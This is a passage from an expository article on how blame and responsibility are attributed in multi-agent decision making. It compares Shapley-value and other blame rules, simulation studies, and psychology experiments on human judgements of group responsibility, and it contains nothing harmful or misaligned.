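Since $v(\varnothing)$ is the same for every profile, the rule selects the equilibrium with the best balance of total reward and probability of harm, and counts the harm once however many agents there are. Penalizing every agent for the full harm would count it once per agent, so a regulator using that penalty would have to subtract the duplicates before comparing equilibria.

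## What simulations of blame attribution show

A penalty on responsibility makes agents behave better only if their degree of responsibility falls when their behaviour improves. In 2021, Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic examined this condition in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, using simulated agents that act over many steps. They found that the Shapley value can give an agent more blame after it improves its policy, or strategy. Their study and the later ones below predate Mu and Najib's definition of May 2026, so none tests it. But the 2021 Shapley rule is nearly the same measure, and the newer definition shares its main weakness.

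### Blame for a shared shortfall

The agents in the 2021 study all receive the same reward. The outcome is their expected return, a sum of rewards in which later rewards count slightly less. The shortfall is the best return they could have achieved together minus the return their actual policies give. Each coalition's shortfall is how much its members could have added to the return by changing their policies while everyone else kept theirs.

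Mu and Najib instead let the outsiders change their behavior, but as with Friedenberg and Halpern's group blame, this leads to the same Shapley shares. If the return is minus the probability of a crash, the 2021 rule therefore gives each agent exactly its degree of responsibility. A return can also include fuel use or delay, which Mu and Najib's outcomes leave out.

The researchers compare five rules:

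- marginal contribution, which blames each agent for its own shortfall (its but-for effect);
- the Shapley value of the coalition shortfalls;
- the Banzhaf index of the same shortfalls;
- max-efficient rationality, which assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any coalition for more than its own shortfall;
- average participation, their own proposal, which averages the shortfalls of all non-empty coalitions and splits each coalition's part equally among its pivotal members, meaning those who make a difference to at least one coalition.

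One of the two test environments is a small graph with an upper and a lower level. Four agents, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, each choose a level at every step. The group gains 1 if the total weight on the lower level reaches a threshold and loses 1 otherwise. The threshold is 1, 7, 9 or 10 in the four versions of the task, so reaching it takes at least one, two, three or four agents respectively. Under the policies being assessed, every agent always chooses the upper level. The weights determine the total blame as a multiple of the shortfall.

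| Rule | One agent needed | Two needed | Three needed | Four needed | Can a better policy raise an agent's blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Banzhaf index | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.07 | Only if it changes which agents are pivotal |

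Marginal contribution assigns four times the shortfall in total when any agent could have prevented it alone, and assigns no blame when two agents have to cooperate. Shapley values always add up to exactly the shortfall. When two agents are needed, the agent with weight 4 gets 7/12 because no group can succeed without it, the agent with weight 3 gets 3/12, and the others get 1/12 each. For a task that requires coordination, this is much more informative than the zeros from marginal contribution. The last column shows the drawback of using the Shapley value.

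### When better behaviour raises blame

The researchers call the property in that column performance monotonicity. If one agent switches to a policy that gives the group an equal or higher return, while the others keep their policies, that agent's blame must not rise. Their counterexample for the Shapley value is a one-step game with two agents, each with three actions. It is easier to follow as a story, with the returns converted into probabilities of harm.

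Two technicians find a leaking valve. Each can do nothing, patch it or replace it. If both do nothing, a flood is certain. If either patches the valve, the probability of a flood is 0.55, and the patch prevents the other from replacing it. If at least one replaces the valve and neither patches it, there is no flood. Technician 2 does nothing.

| Technician 1 | Probability of a flood | Technician 1's degree | Technician 2's degree |
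|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patches the valve | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Replaces the valve | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching nearly halves the risk of a flood but raises technician 1's degree of responsibility from 0.5 to 0.55. If both technicians do nothing, either could have prevented the flood, so they share the responsibility. After the patch, technician 2 can no longer affect the outcome, so technician 1 is responsible for all of the remaining risk.

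The figure of 0.55 can be defended as a description, since technician 1 did remove a colleague's chance to help, but it is harmful as the basis for a penalty. Suppose the responsibility weight $\lambda$ is 10, replacing the valve costs 6, and patching is free. If technician 2 is idle, technician 1's total cost is 5 for doing nothing, 5.5 for patching and 6 for replacing. Technician 2 faces the same costs, so both doing nothing is an equilibrium, and the flood is certain. If the penalty of 10 were on the flood itself, technician 1's costs would be 10, 5.5 and 6, and technician 1 would patch the valve.

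Replacing the Shapley value with another fair rule would not help, because Mu and Najib prove that no rule combines performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property. The technician example shows why. If both technicians do nothing, symmetry and efficiency require 0.5 each. After the patch, technician 2 is a null player, so efficiency gives the whole 0.55 to technician 1. Mu and Najib want all three fairness properties, so they have to accept that better behaviour can raise responsibility.

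Average participation instead violates efficiency. Under this method, technician 1's blame would fall from 0.5 to about 0.37 after the patch. But if the patch reduced the risk only to 0.95, technician 1's blame would rise to about 0.63, because technician 2 would stop being pivotal and technician 1 would no longer share the blame with anyone.

### Blame for precautions

The other test environment is a grid of 64 cells in which two agents control the same moving figure. Entering most cells carries a penalty of 0.01, but the penalty is 0.02 for some cells and 0.5 for dangerous ones. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Agent 1 steers, but it sometimes follows a plan that treats the cells with higher penalties as ordinary ones. Agent 2 can override it with the best move, for a penalty of 0.05 each time. Agent 2 chooses its policy using a model of how reliable agent 1 is, and the researchers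 vary this model's accuracy.

Agent 2 serves the group best when its model is correct. Under marginal contribution and average participation it then also receives the least blame. Under the Shapley value it does not, so it would receive less blame if it misjudged its partner. (With two agents, the Banzhaf index gives the same result.)

This result follows from the formula. Agent 2's Shapley blame is half of what it could have added by changing its own policy, plus half of the shortfall that would remain if agent 1 had responded optimally to agent 2's actual policy. If agent 2 responds optimally to a careless partner, the first term is 0. But it still receives blame for half of what its overrides would have wasted with a perfect partner.

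The same thing can happen with Mu and Najib's degree when a precaution is itself risky. Suppose a car's autopilot drives in a way that causes a crash with probability 0.15, although it could have driven with no risk of a crash. A safety driver can take over, which makes the crash probability 0.1 whatever the autopilot does.

| Safety driver | Probability of a crash | Driver adds if first | Driver adds if second | Driver's degree |
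|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Leaves the autopilot on | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Taking over is the right decision with this autopilot, but it doubles the driver's degree of responsibility. A driver who cared only about responsibility would leave the autopilot on, however small $\lambda$ was. The junction does not have this problem, because braking is always the best precaution there.

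The grid experiment reveals a bad incentive, but it does not test whether learning agents would find and exploit cases where it arises. The researchers fixed the policies before they calculated any blame, and they did not penalize any agent.

They also point out that rules of this kind ignore whether conduct was lawful. In their example, one driver runs a stop sign but could not have avoided the resulting accident. The other obeys the law but would probably have avoided the accident by speeding. A rule based on outcomes gives more blame to the law-abiding driver, and so does the degree of responsibility if speeding is among the available actions. A modeller who wants lawful driving must therefore leave unlawful actions out of the comparison.

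### When investigators have to estimate policies

Mu and Najib take the strategy profile as given, but an investigator may have to estimate it from recorded behaviour. The 2021 study compares three ways to calculate Shapley blame from uncertain policies:

- Use the best estimate as if it were correct. In the simulations this typically over-blamed agents, and the excess grew with the uncertainty.
- Among all plausible profiles, use the one with the highest return. The total blame then never exceeds the true shortfall, but an individual agent can still get too much.
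- For each agent separately, use a figure no higher than its lowest blame under any plausible profile. No agent then gets more than its true share.

The researchers call the last method's guarantee Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The method distributed less blame as uncertainty grew. It took about 92 seconds on the graph, compared with about two seconds for the Shapley value of known policies.

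Suppose each car at the junction actually brakes half the time, which gives car 1 a degree of 0.28. An investigator who estimates both braking probabilities at 0.4 would calculate 0.35. One who knows only that both probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and uses the lowest degree possible within that range, would calculate 0.22.

When the researchers applied the cautious approach to all five rules, average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full information. The Shapley value distributed more blame in total but deviated further. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the possible errors were fairly small. A rule may be robust to such errors simply because it assigns little blame.

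Caution also changes incentives. If a regulator penalizes each agent for the lowest degree of responsibility compatible with the evidence, an agent whose policy is hard to estimate gets a smaller penalty than an equally dangerous agent whose program the regulator has. Raising $\lambda$ to compensate would over-penalize the agents that are easy to inspect.

### From average performance to a single run

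A return is an average over all possible chance outcomes, but an inquiry usually begins with one accident. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) therefore study recorded runs in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Their agents share an environment that each may observe only in part. To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, the researchers change the action and replay the run with every chance event kept as it was. The other agents follow their actual policies and may react to the change. Unlike Mu and Najib's outsiders, they do not switch to preventing the harm.

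Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that a definition of causation must consider what an agent knew when it acted. Suppose a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine, and a watching assassin poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The latest version of Halpern and Pearl's theory counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because the victim would have survived if the antidote had gone into the wine and the poison had stayed there. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition counts only the poisoning as a cause. Mu and Najib's degree is consistent with this. It is 1 for the assassin and 0 for the bodyguard, because the bodyguard could not have saved the victim while the assassin's strategy stayed the same.

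In another example, an assassin has two opportunities to poison a glass of water and uses the first. If she would have done nothing at the second, an extension of Chockler and Halpern's measure gives her responsibility 1. If she would have used the second after missing the first, it gives her only 1/2, because two of her actions would have to be different for the victim to live. The measure therefore makes her less responsible for being more determined to kill. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by not counting an agent's own fallback actions, so she gets 1 in both cases. Mu and Najib's definition gives the same result because it lets an agent replace its whole strategy.

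To see how often such problems arise, the researchers simulated Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. In most runs of a version with 12 actions in total, Halpern and Pearl's definition treated at least two actions as parts of causes even though the agent would have had different information in the imagined alternative. The but-for test did so for at least three. After corrections, the largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the rule for assigning responsibility. These figures measure how much the definitions disagree but cannot establish which is right, because the researchers set the standard of correctness themselves.

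Replaying a run also requires more information than a concurrent stochastic game contains. Suppose car 1 carried on at the junction, car 2 braked, and they crashed, and we want the probability that they would still have crashed if car 1 had braked too. The table of transition probabilities gives a 0.6 chance of a crash when only car 2 brakes and 0.12 when both brake, but not how often the same chance conditions would cause a crash in both cases. Depending on that overlap, the probability we want can be anything from 0 to 0.2. It is 0.2 if the two cars' brakes fail independently, but that is an extra assumption about the brakes. In their simulations, Triantafyllou and colleagues choose a class of models that excludes some implausible answers. Mu and Najib's degree avoids the problem because it uses only the probabilities in the table.

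Later papers kept the focus on recorded runs. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) proposes a tree search that finds causes with less computation by sampling promising combinations of changed actions. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits the total effect of changing one action into the part that passes through the agents' later actions and the part that passes through the environment, then divides the first part among the agents. If a nurse misreads a chart and two doctors then act on the mistake, this approach can estimate how much of the harm came through each doctor's response. Mu and Najib's degree gives one number for an agent's entire strategy, so a penalty based on it does not show which action the agent should change.

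### Credit for agents that learn

Researchers have also used Shapley values to train groups of learning agents. A team reward does not show how much each agent contributed, so they use the Shapley value to estimate each agent's share. In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) ask whether one can assign credit without any reward, using only the policies of trained agents.

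The method applies the agents' simultaneous actions one at a time. After each action, it measures how the policies of the agents yet to act have changed, then averages the change over the possible orders and the length of the game. One version gives an agent credit for making its teammates more certain about what to do. For example, if player 1 steps on a key that opens a door, player 2's choice between two routes might shift from 50–50 to 90–10. Player 2's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so player 1 gets a credit of about 0.53 bits.

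Selmonaj and colleagues report that, in cooperative and competitive tasks, the method identifies behaviour that helps the team, sometimes by making teammates more decisive and sometimes by keeping their options open. Since either effect can be good, the number has to be interpreted. For example, a robot that blocks every exit but one makes its teammates more certain, whether or not that exit is safe.

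This method compares a teammate's policy before and after an action, with no outsider trying to prevent anything. It therefore measures influence, which an agent can have without causing harm. Penalizing influence would discourage useful help as well as dangerous interference. A penalty based on Mu and Najib's degree of responsibility would at least be tied to a specified harm, but an agent trained with it would have the safety driver's incentive to leave a careless autopilot in charge.

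## How people divide blame in groups

Mu and Najib say that responsibility may depend on what agents are able to do, and cite *Blame the Skilled* (Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado, 2011) in support. In that experiment, 52 participants judged teams in an imaginary game show. Two players each threw one dart, and the team won if at least one dart hit the centre. Participants first saw 20 practice throws by each player. Skilled players had hit the centre 15 times and unskilled players 6 times.

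Each participant judged 27 teams, covering every pairing of skill levels and every combination of landing places. They rated each player's blame for a loss, or credit for a win, from 0 to 10, and knew that the ratings would affect that player's pay. The clearest test of whether skill affected the ratings comes from teams with one skilled and one unskilled player whose darts landed in the same region. The table counts participants by whom they favoured in these cases.

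| Where both darts landed | Equal ratings | More to the unskilled player | More to the skilled player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (credit) | 34 | 9 | 9 |
| Middle ring (blame) | 17 | 9 | 26 |
| Outer ring (blame) | 18 | 12 | 22 |

Skill therefore raised blame but not credit. Averaged over all teams, skilled players received 6.4 for losses and unskilled players 5.7, while both received 6.1 for wins. Gerstenberg and colleagues write that a majority blamed the skilled player more when both darts missed, but 26 is half of the participants and 22 is fewer than half.

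Taken literally, Mu and Najib's definition gives every player who did their best a degree of responsibility of 0 for a loss, because they could not have made the loss less likely and the degree does not depend on how the throw turned out. Participants still blamed the players, perhaps because they took a miss as a sign of poor effort. When they later explained some of the throws, they attributed good ones to high effort and resistance to pressure, and bad ones to the opposite.

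If we model a miss as a failure to try, the game has the same form as the junction. A player who tries still misses with probability 0.25 if skilled and 0.7 if unskilled. When neither player tries in a team with one skilled and one unskilled player, the skilled player's degree of responsibility is 0.64 and the unskilled player's is 0.19. Averaged over all the losing teams in the experiment, the degrees are about 0.53 for skilled players and 0.23 for unskilled ones. Participants also blamed the skilled players more, but by a much smaller margin.

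For credit, they did not even agree on the direction. If both players try, the skilled player's degree for winning is again 0.64 and the other player's is 0.19, so the skilled player should get more credit as well as more blame. Gerstenberg and colleagues explain the asymmetry by saying that people readily imagine how a bad result could have gone better, but seldom imagine how a good one could have gone worse. The experiment therefore supports Mu and Najib's claim about harm, but not the same claim about good outcomes.

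An experiment like this can show whether people will find a division of blame fair, which matters to an insurer or a regulator, whose decisions others have to accept. But it cannot show whether the division is fair. For example, participants gave more blame for a dart in the outer ring than for one in the middle ring (6.5 against 5.6), although the rules treated all misses alike. This could be a mistake or a reasonable response to carelessness, and recruiting more participants would not settle which.

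### When others also contributed

If both darts hit the centre, either one would have been enough to win. If each hit is treated as the player's choice, the degree of responsibility is 1 for a player who hits alone and 1/2 for each player when both hit. Participants, however, gave a successful player almost the same rating whether the teammate missed (8.77) or hit (8.75).

Gerstenberg and colleagues suspect that this happened because the ratings affected each player's pay separately, which encouraged participants to judge the players one by one. In a 2010 experiment by two of them, the team was paid as a whole, and people took the other players' performance into account. So whether people treat responsibility as a total to be shared may depend on what they think the ratings are for. The darts ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, and two successful players, each rated on a ten-point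 scale, together received more than 17 points. These ratings do not refute efficiency, because a slider has no natural unit, but they do not support it either.

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, review experiments in which people hold someone more responsible when fewer other changes would have made that person decisive. They compare an 11-member committee that passes one policy by 10 votes to 1 and another by 6 to 5. Chockler and Halpern's rule gives each supporter a degree of responsibility of 1/5 in the first vote and 1 in the second, while the Shapley value gives 1/10 and 1/6. Both rules assign more responsibility in the close vote, but the increase is fivefold under Chockler and Halpern's rule and less than twofold under the Shapley value. To favour either rule, an experiment would have to compare the sizes of people's ratings, not just their order.

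Bystanders are a better case for the Shapley value, because people feel less responsible when more bystanders are present. If any one of five bystanders could have prevented a harm and none did, they are in the same position as the factories that killed the fish only by acting together. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's rule but a Shapley value of 1/5.

Psychologists have usually explained this diffusion with a second quantity. *Causal responsibility and counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) combines pivotality, whether an agent made a difference to the outcome, with criticality, how important the agent seemed before anyone acted. A bystander in a large crowd is pivotal but not critical. The paper's model explains earlier results and those of a new experiment that varied both quantities. The Shapley value gets the bystander case right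 without a separate measure of prior importance, but this does not make it a better model of the other results.

As the factories of different sizes showed, the Shapley value, unlike Chockler and Halpern's rule, also reflects the number of ways an agent could be decisive. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports three experiments in which people were sensitive to this number. Participants blamed a player more for a team's loss when a complement (a teammate whose success was also needed) had succeeded than when a substitute (a teammate whose success could replace the player's) had succeeded.

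The degree of responsibility follows the same pattern in an invented example. A parcel is delivered only if the driver arrives and at least one of two clerks is at the desk. Clerk A is away. If the driver arrives but clerk B is also away, A's degree of responsibility for the failed delivery is 1/2. If B is at the desk but the driver does not arrive, A's degree is 0, because A's absence made no difference to any coalition.

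### Who would have stepped in

Wu and Gerstenberg's own experiments concern replacements. In their story, a ship needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Three people help and the ship gets built, but the village has other craftspeople who might have helped if asked. The researchers calculate how replaceable a helper was as the probability that at least one substitute would have been available:

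$$\text{replaceability} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that substitute $i$ would have said yes.

In the first experiment, 50 participants rated craftspeople and another 50 rated gears in a machine that worked by the same rules. Each contributor had between zero and three possible replacements. Ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, and the first replacement had the largest effect. For craftspeople, the fitted ratings start at about 88 out of 100 for someone irreplaceable and would fall to about 60 for someone certain to be replaced. The model described 32 of the 50 participants better than a model that gave every contributor the same rating. A second experiment showed that people also consider how likely replacements are to be available.

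To compare this with the degree of responsibility, suppose only the carpenter has a replacement, who would certainly have helped. Because the outcome is that the ship gets built, agents outside a coalition refuse to help.

| | No replacements | One spare carpenter |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter who helped | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Spare carpenter | – | 1/12 |
| Blacksmith | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Tailor | 1/3 | 5/12 |

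The degree of the carpenter who helped falls by three quarters, while people's ratings would fall by about a third. The change also raises the degrees of the blacksmith and the tailor, although in Wu and Gerstenberg's model a person's rating depends only on that person's own replacements. The spare carpenter, who did no work, gets as much credit as the one who built the ship, because a strategy counts even if the agent never has to use it. The participants did not rate the spares, but it seems very unlikely that they would have given them equal credit.

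The same feature resembles a familiar excuse for harm, that someone else would have done it anyway. If one trader sells a dangerous product that a second trader would otherwise have sold, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the sale. People do reason like this about themselves. Wu and Gerstenberg cite an experiment in which more participants were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. But Wu and Gerstenberg's own study tested only successful outcomes, so its ratings do not show whether observers accept the excuse.

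### Effort, knowledge and likely alternatives

Ability can affect blame because an able person could have done more. *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks* (Xiang, Landy and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 717 participants. The model that best described people's judgements used both how hard the agents tried and how hard they could have tried.

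Suppose Ana and Ben try to lift a fallen tree off a road, which takes 12 units of force. Ana can exert 10 units but exerts only 5. Ben can exert 5 and does. Ana's degree of responsibility for the failure is 1 and Ben's is 0, and a judge who considers effort would also blame Ana more. If the tree took 20 units, they couldn't have lifted it even at full effort, so both degrees would be 0. A judge who also considers actual effort would still blame Ana for holding back.

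People also consider what a player knew, even when that knowledge didn't affect how the result came about. *Rational order effects in responsibility attributions* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and colleagues, 2011) studied players who acted one after another. People discounted the last player's performance only if she knew that the result was already settled. The degree of responsibility can reproduce this, since a strategy may depend on what has already happened. Suppose a team loses if either of two players fails, and both fail. If the second player would have failed in any case, each has a degree of 1/2. If she would have succeeded but gave up because she saw the first player fail, the first player has a degree of 1 and she has 0.

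It is less able to reflect which alternatives people find likely, because its baseline is always the best one available. *Why blame Bob?*, a 2012 study of coin-tossing scenarios, suggests that people sample alternatives according to how probable they were beforehand. If observers at the junction imagine an ordinary driver who brakes nine times in ten, and car 2 never brakes, they will think that car 1 could have lowered the crash probability by 0.72 instead of 0.8. A driver who was more careful than usual could also earn credit by this standard. The same study found signs that people picture a situation differently when they assign blame themselves than when they predict how others will assign it, so even one person may not have a single view of what seems fair.

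People also consider intention, which the degree leaves out. In 2026, Wu reported three experiments in which agents helped or hindered one another. A model combining inferred intentions with causal attribution best captured people's judgements of responsibility. People may therefore reject a causally correct division of blame if they think one driver meant to cause the crash.

### Direct tests of the Shapley value

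The most direct comparisons between human judgements and Shapley values concern money. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked impartial observers to divide earnings among three people. In their opening example, three musicians can earn 900 dollars as a trio. Musicians 1 and 2 can earn 800 as a duo, 1 and 3 can earn 600, and 2 and 3 can earn 400. Nobody can earn anything alone. The Shapley value gives musicians 1, 2 and 3 400, 300 and 200 dollars, respectively.

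Average choices lay between the Shapley value and an equal split, with a weight of about 37 per cent on the Shapley value. For the musicians, that would mean payments of 337, 300 and 263. The weight was about 1.5 times as large when observers read stories about musicians as when they judged abstract baskets of goods. Average choices satisfied symmetry and additivity but violated the null-player axiom, because people who added nothing still received a share.

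d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, found a larger departure when players could earn something alone. They asked 75 people in one experiment and 74 in another to divide 60 gold pieces among three video-game players. In one game, A could earn 2 alone and the others nothing. A and B could earn 40 together, A and C 10, and B and C 12. The Shapley value is 25 each for A and B and 10 for C. Most answers instead lay between an equal split and giving everything to A, whose only advantage over B was those 2 pieces.

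| Axiom | Result |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Not tested, because participants had to distribute all 60 pieces |
| Symmetry | 87 per cent of relevant divisions respected it |
| Null player | Only 11 per cent of relevant divisions gave the null player nothing |
| Additivity | 58 per cent of comparisons respected it, most of them by people who always divided equally |

The conditions in Young's theorem also rule out rewards for null players, so the theorem does not support the Shapley value as a description of these choices. d'Eon and Larson did find support for a weaker condition, that a player who never adds less than another player should not receive less. At least 89 per cent of divisions met it.

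The result for null players probably does not carry over to blame. Sharing a prize with someone who contributed nothing is generous, but the same mixed rule would give car 2 a degree of responsibility of 0.15 even when it is the only car that brakes. In the darts experiment, players who missed got some credit for a teammate's hit (2.1 out of 10), but the experiment cannot show whether people blame innocent players, because a team lost only if both players missed. d'Eon and Larson suggest that people might calculate more carefully when dividing losses.

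Because people pay attention to what each player can do alone, the way a case is described may change how they divide blame. When neither car brakes, the cars can be described by the avoidable risk each creates alone (0.48 and 0.08) or by the risk each could have removed alone (0.8 and 0.4). The degrees of responsibility are the same either way, but people who focus on the individual figures might blame car 1 far more heavily under the first description. An experiment could test this by giving the two descriptions to different groups.

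### Machines as judges and as members of a group

People may increasingly ask language models to divide blame or credit. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' judgments of a collaborative task with seven theories of how people judge. The models mostly judged agents by force, meaning how much each one actually did, whereas people considered both actual and possible effort. A judge who looked only at force would hold Ana and Ben equally responsible for the fallen tree, since each exerted 5 units, although only Ana could have done more. Newer models may answer differently, so anyone using one as a judge should first test it on cases like this.

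For self-driving cars, it also matters how people divide blame between a machine and a person. Wu and Gerstenberg's participants treated gears much as they treated craftspeople, though their ratings fell somewhat more steeply for gears. But each participant saw only people or only gears. A closer test for the junction would put a human driver in one car and software in the other, keep the braking probabilities the same, and swap the driver and the software.
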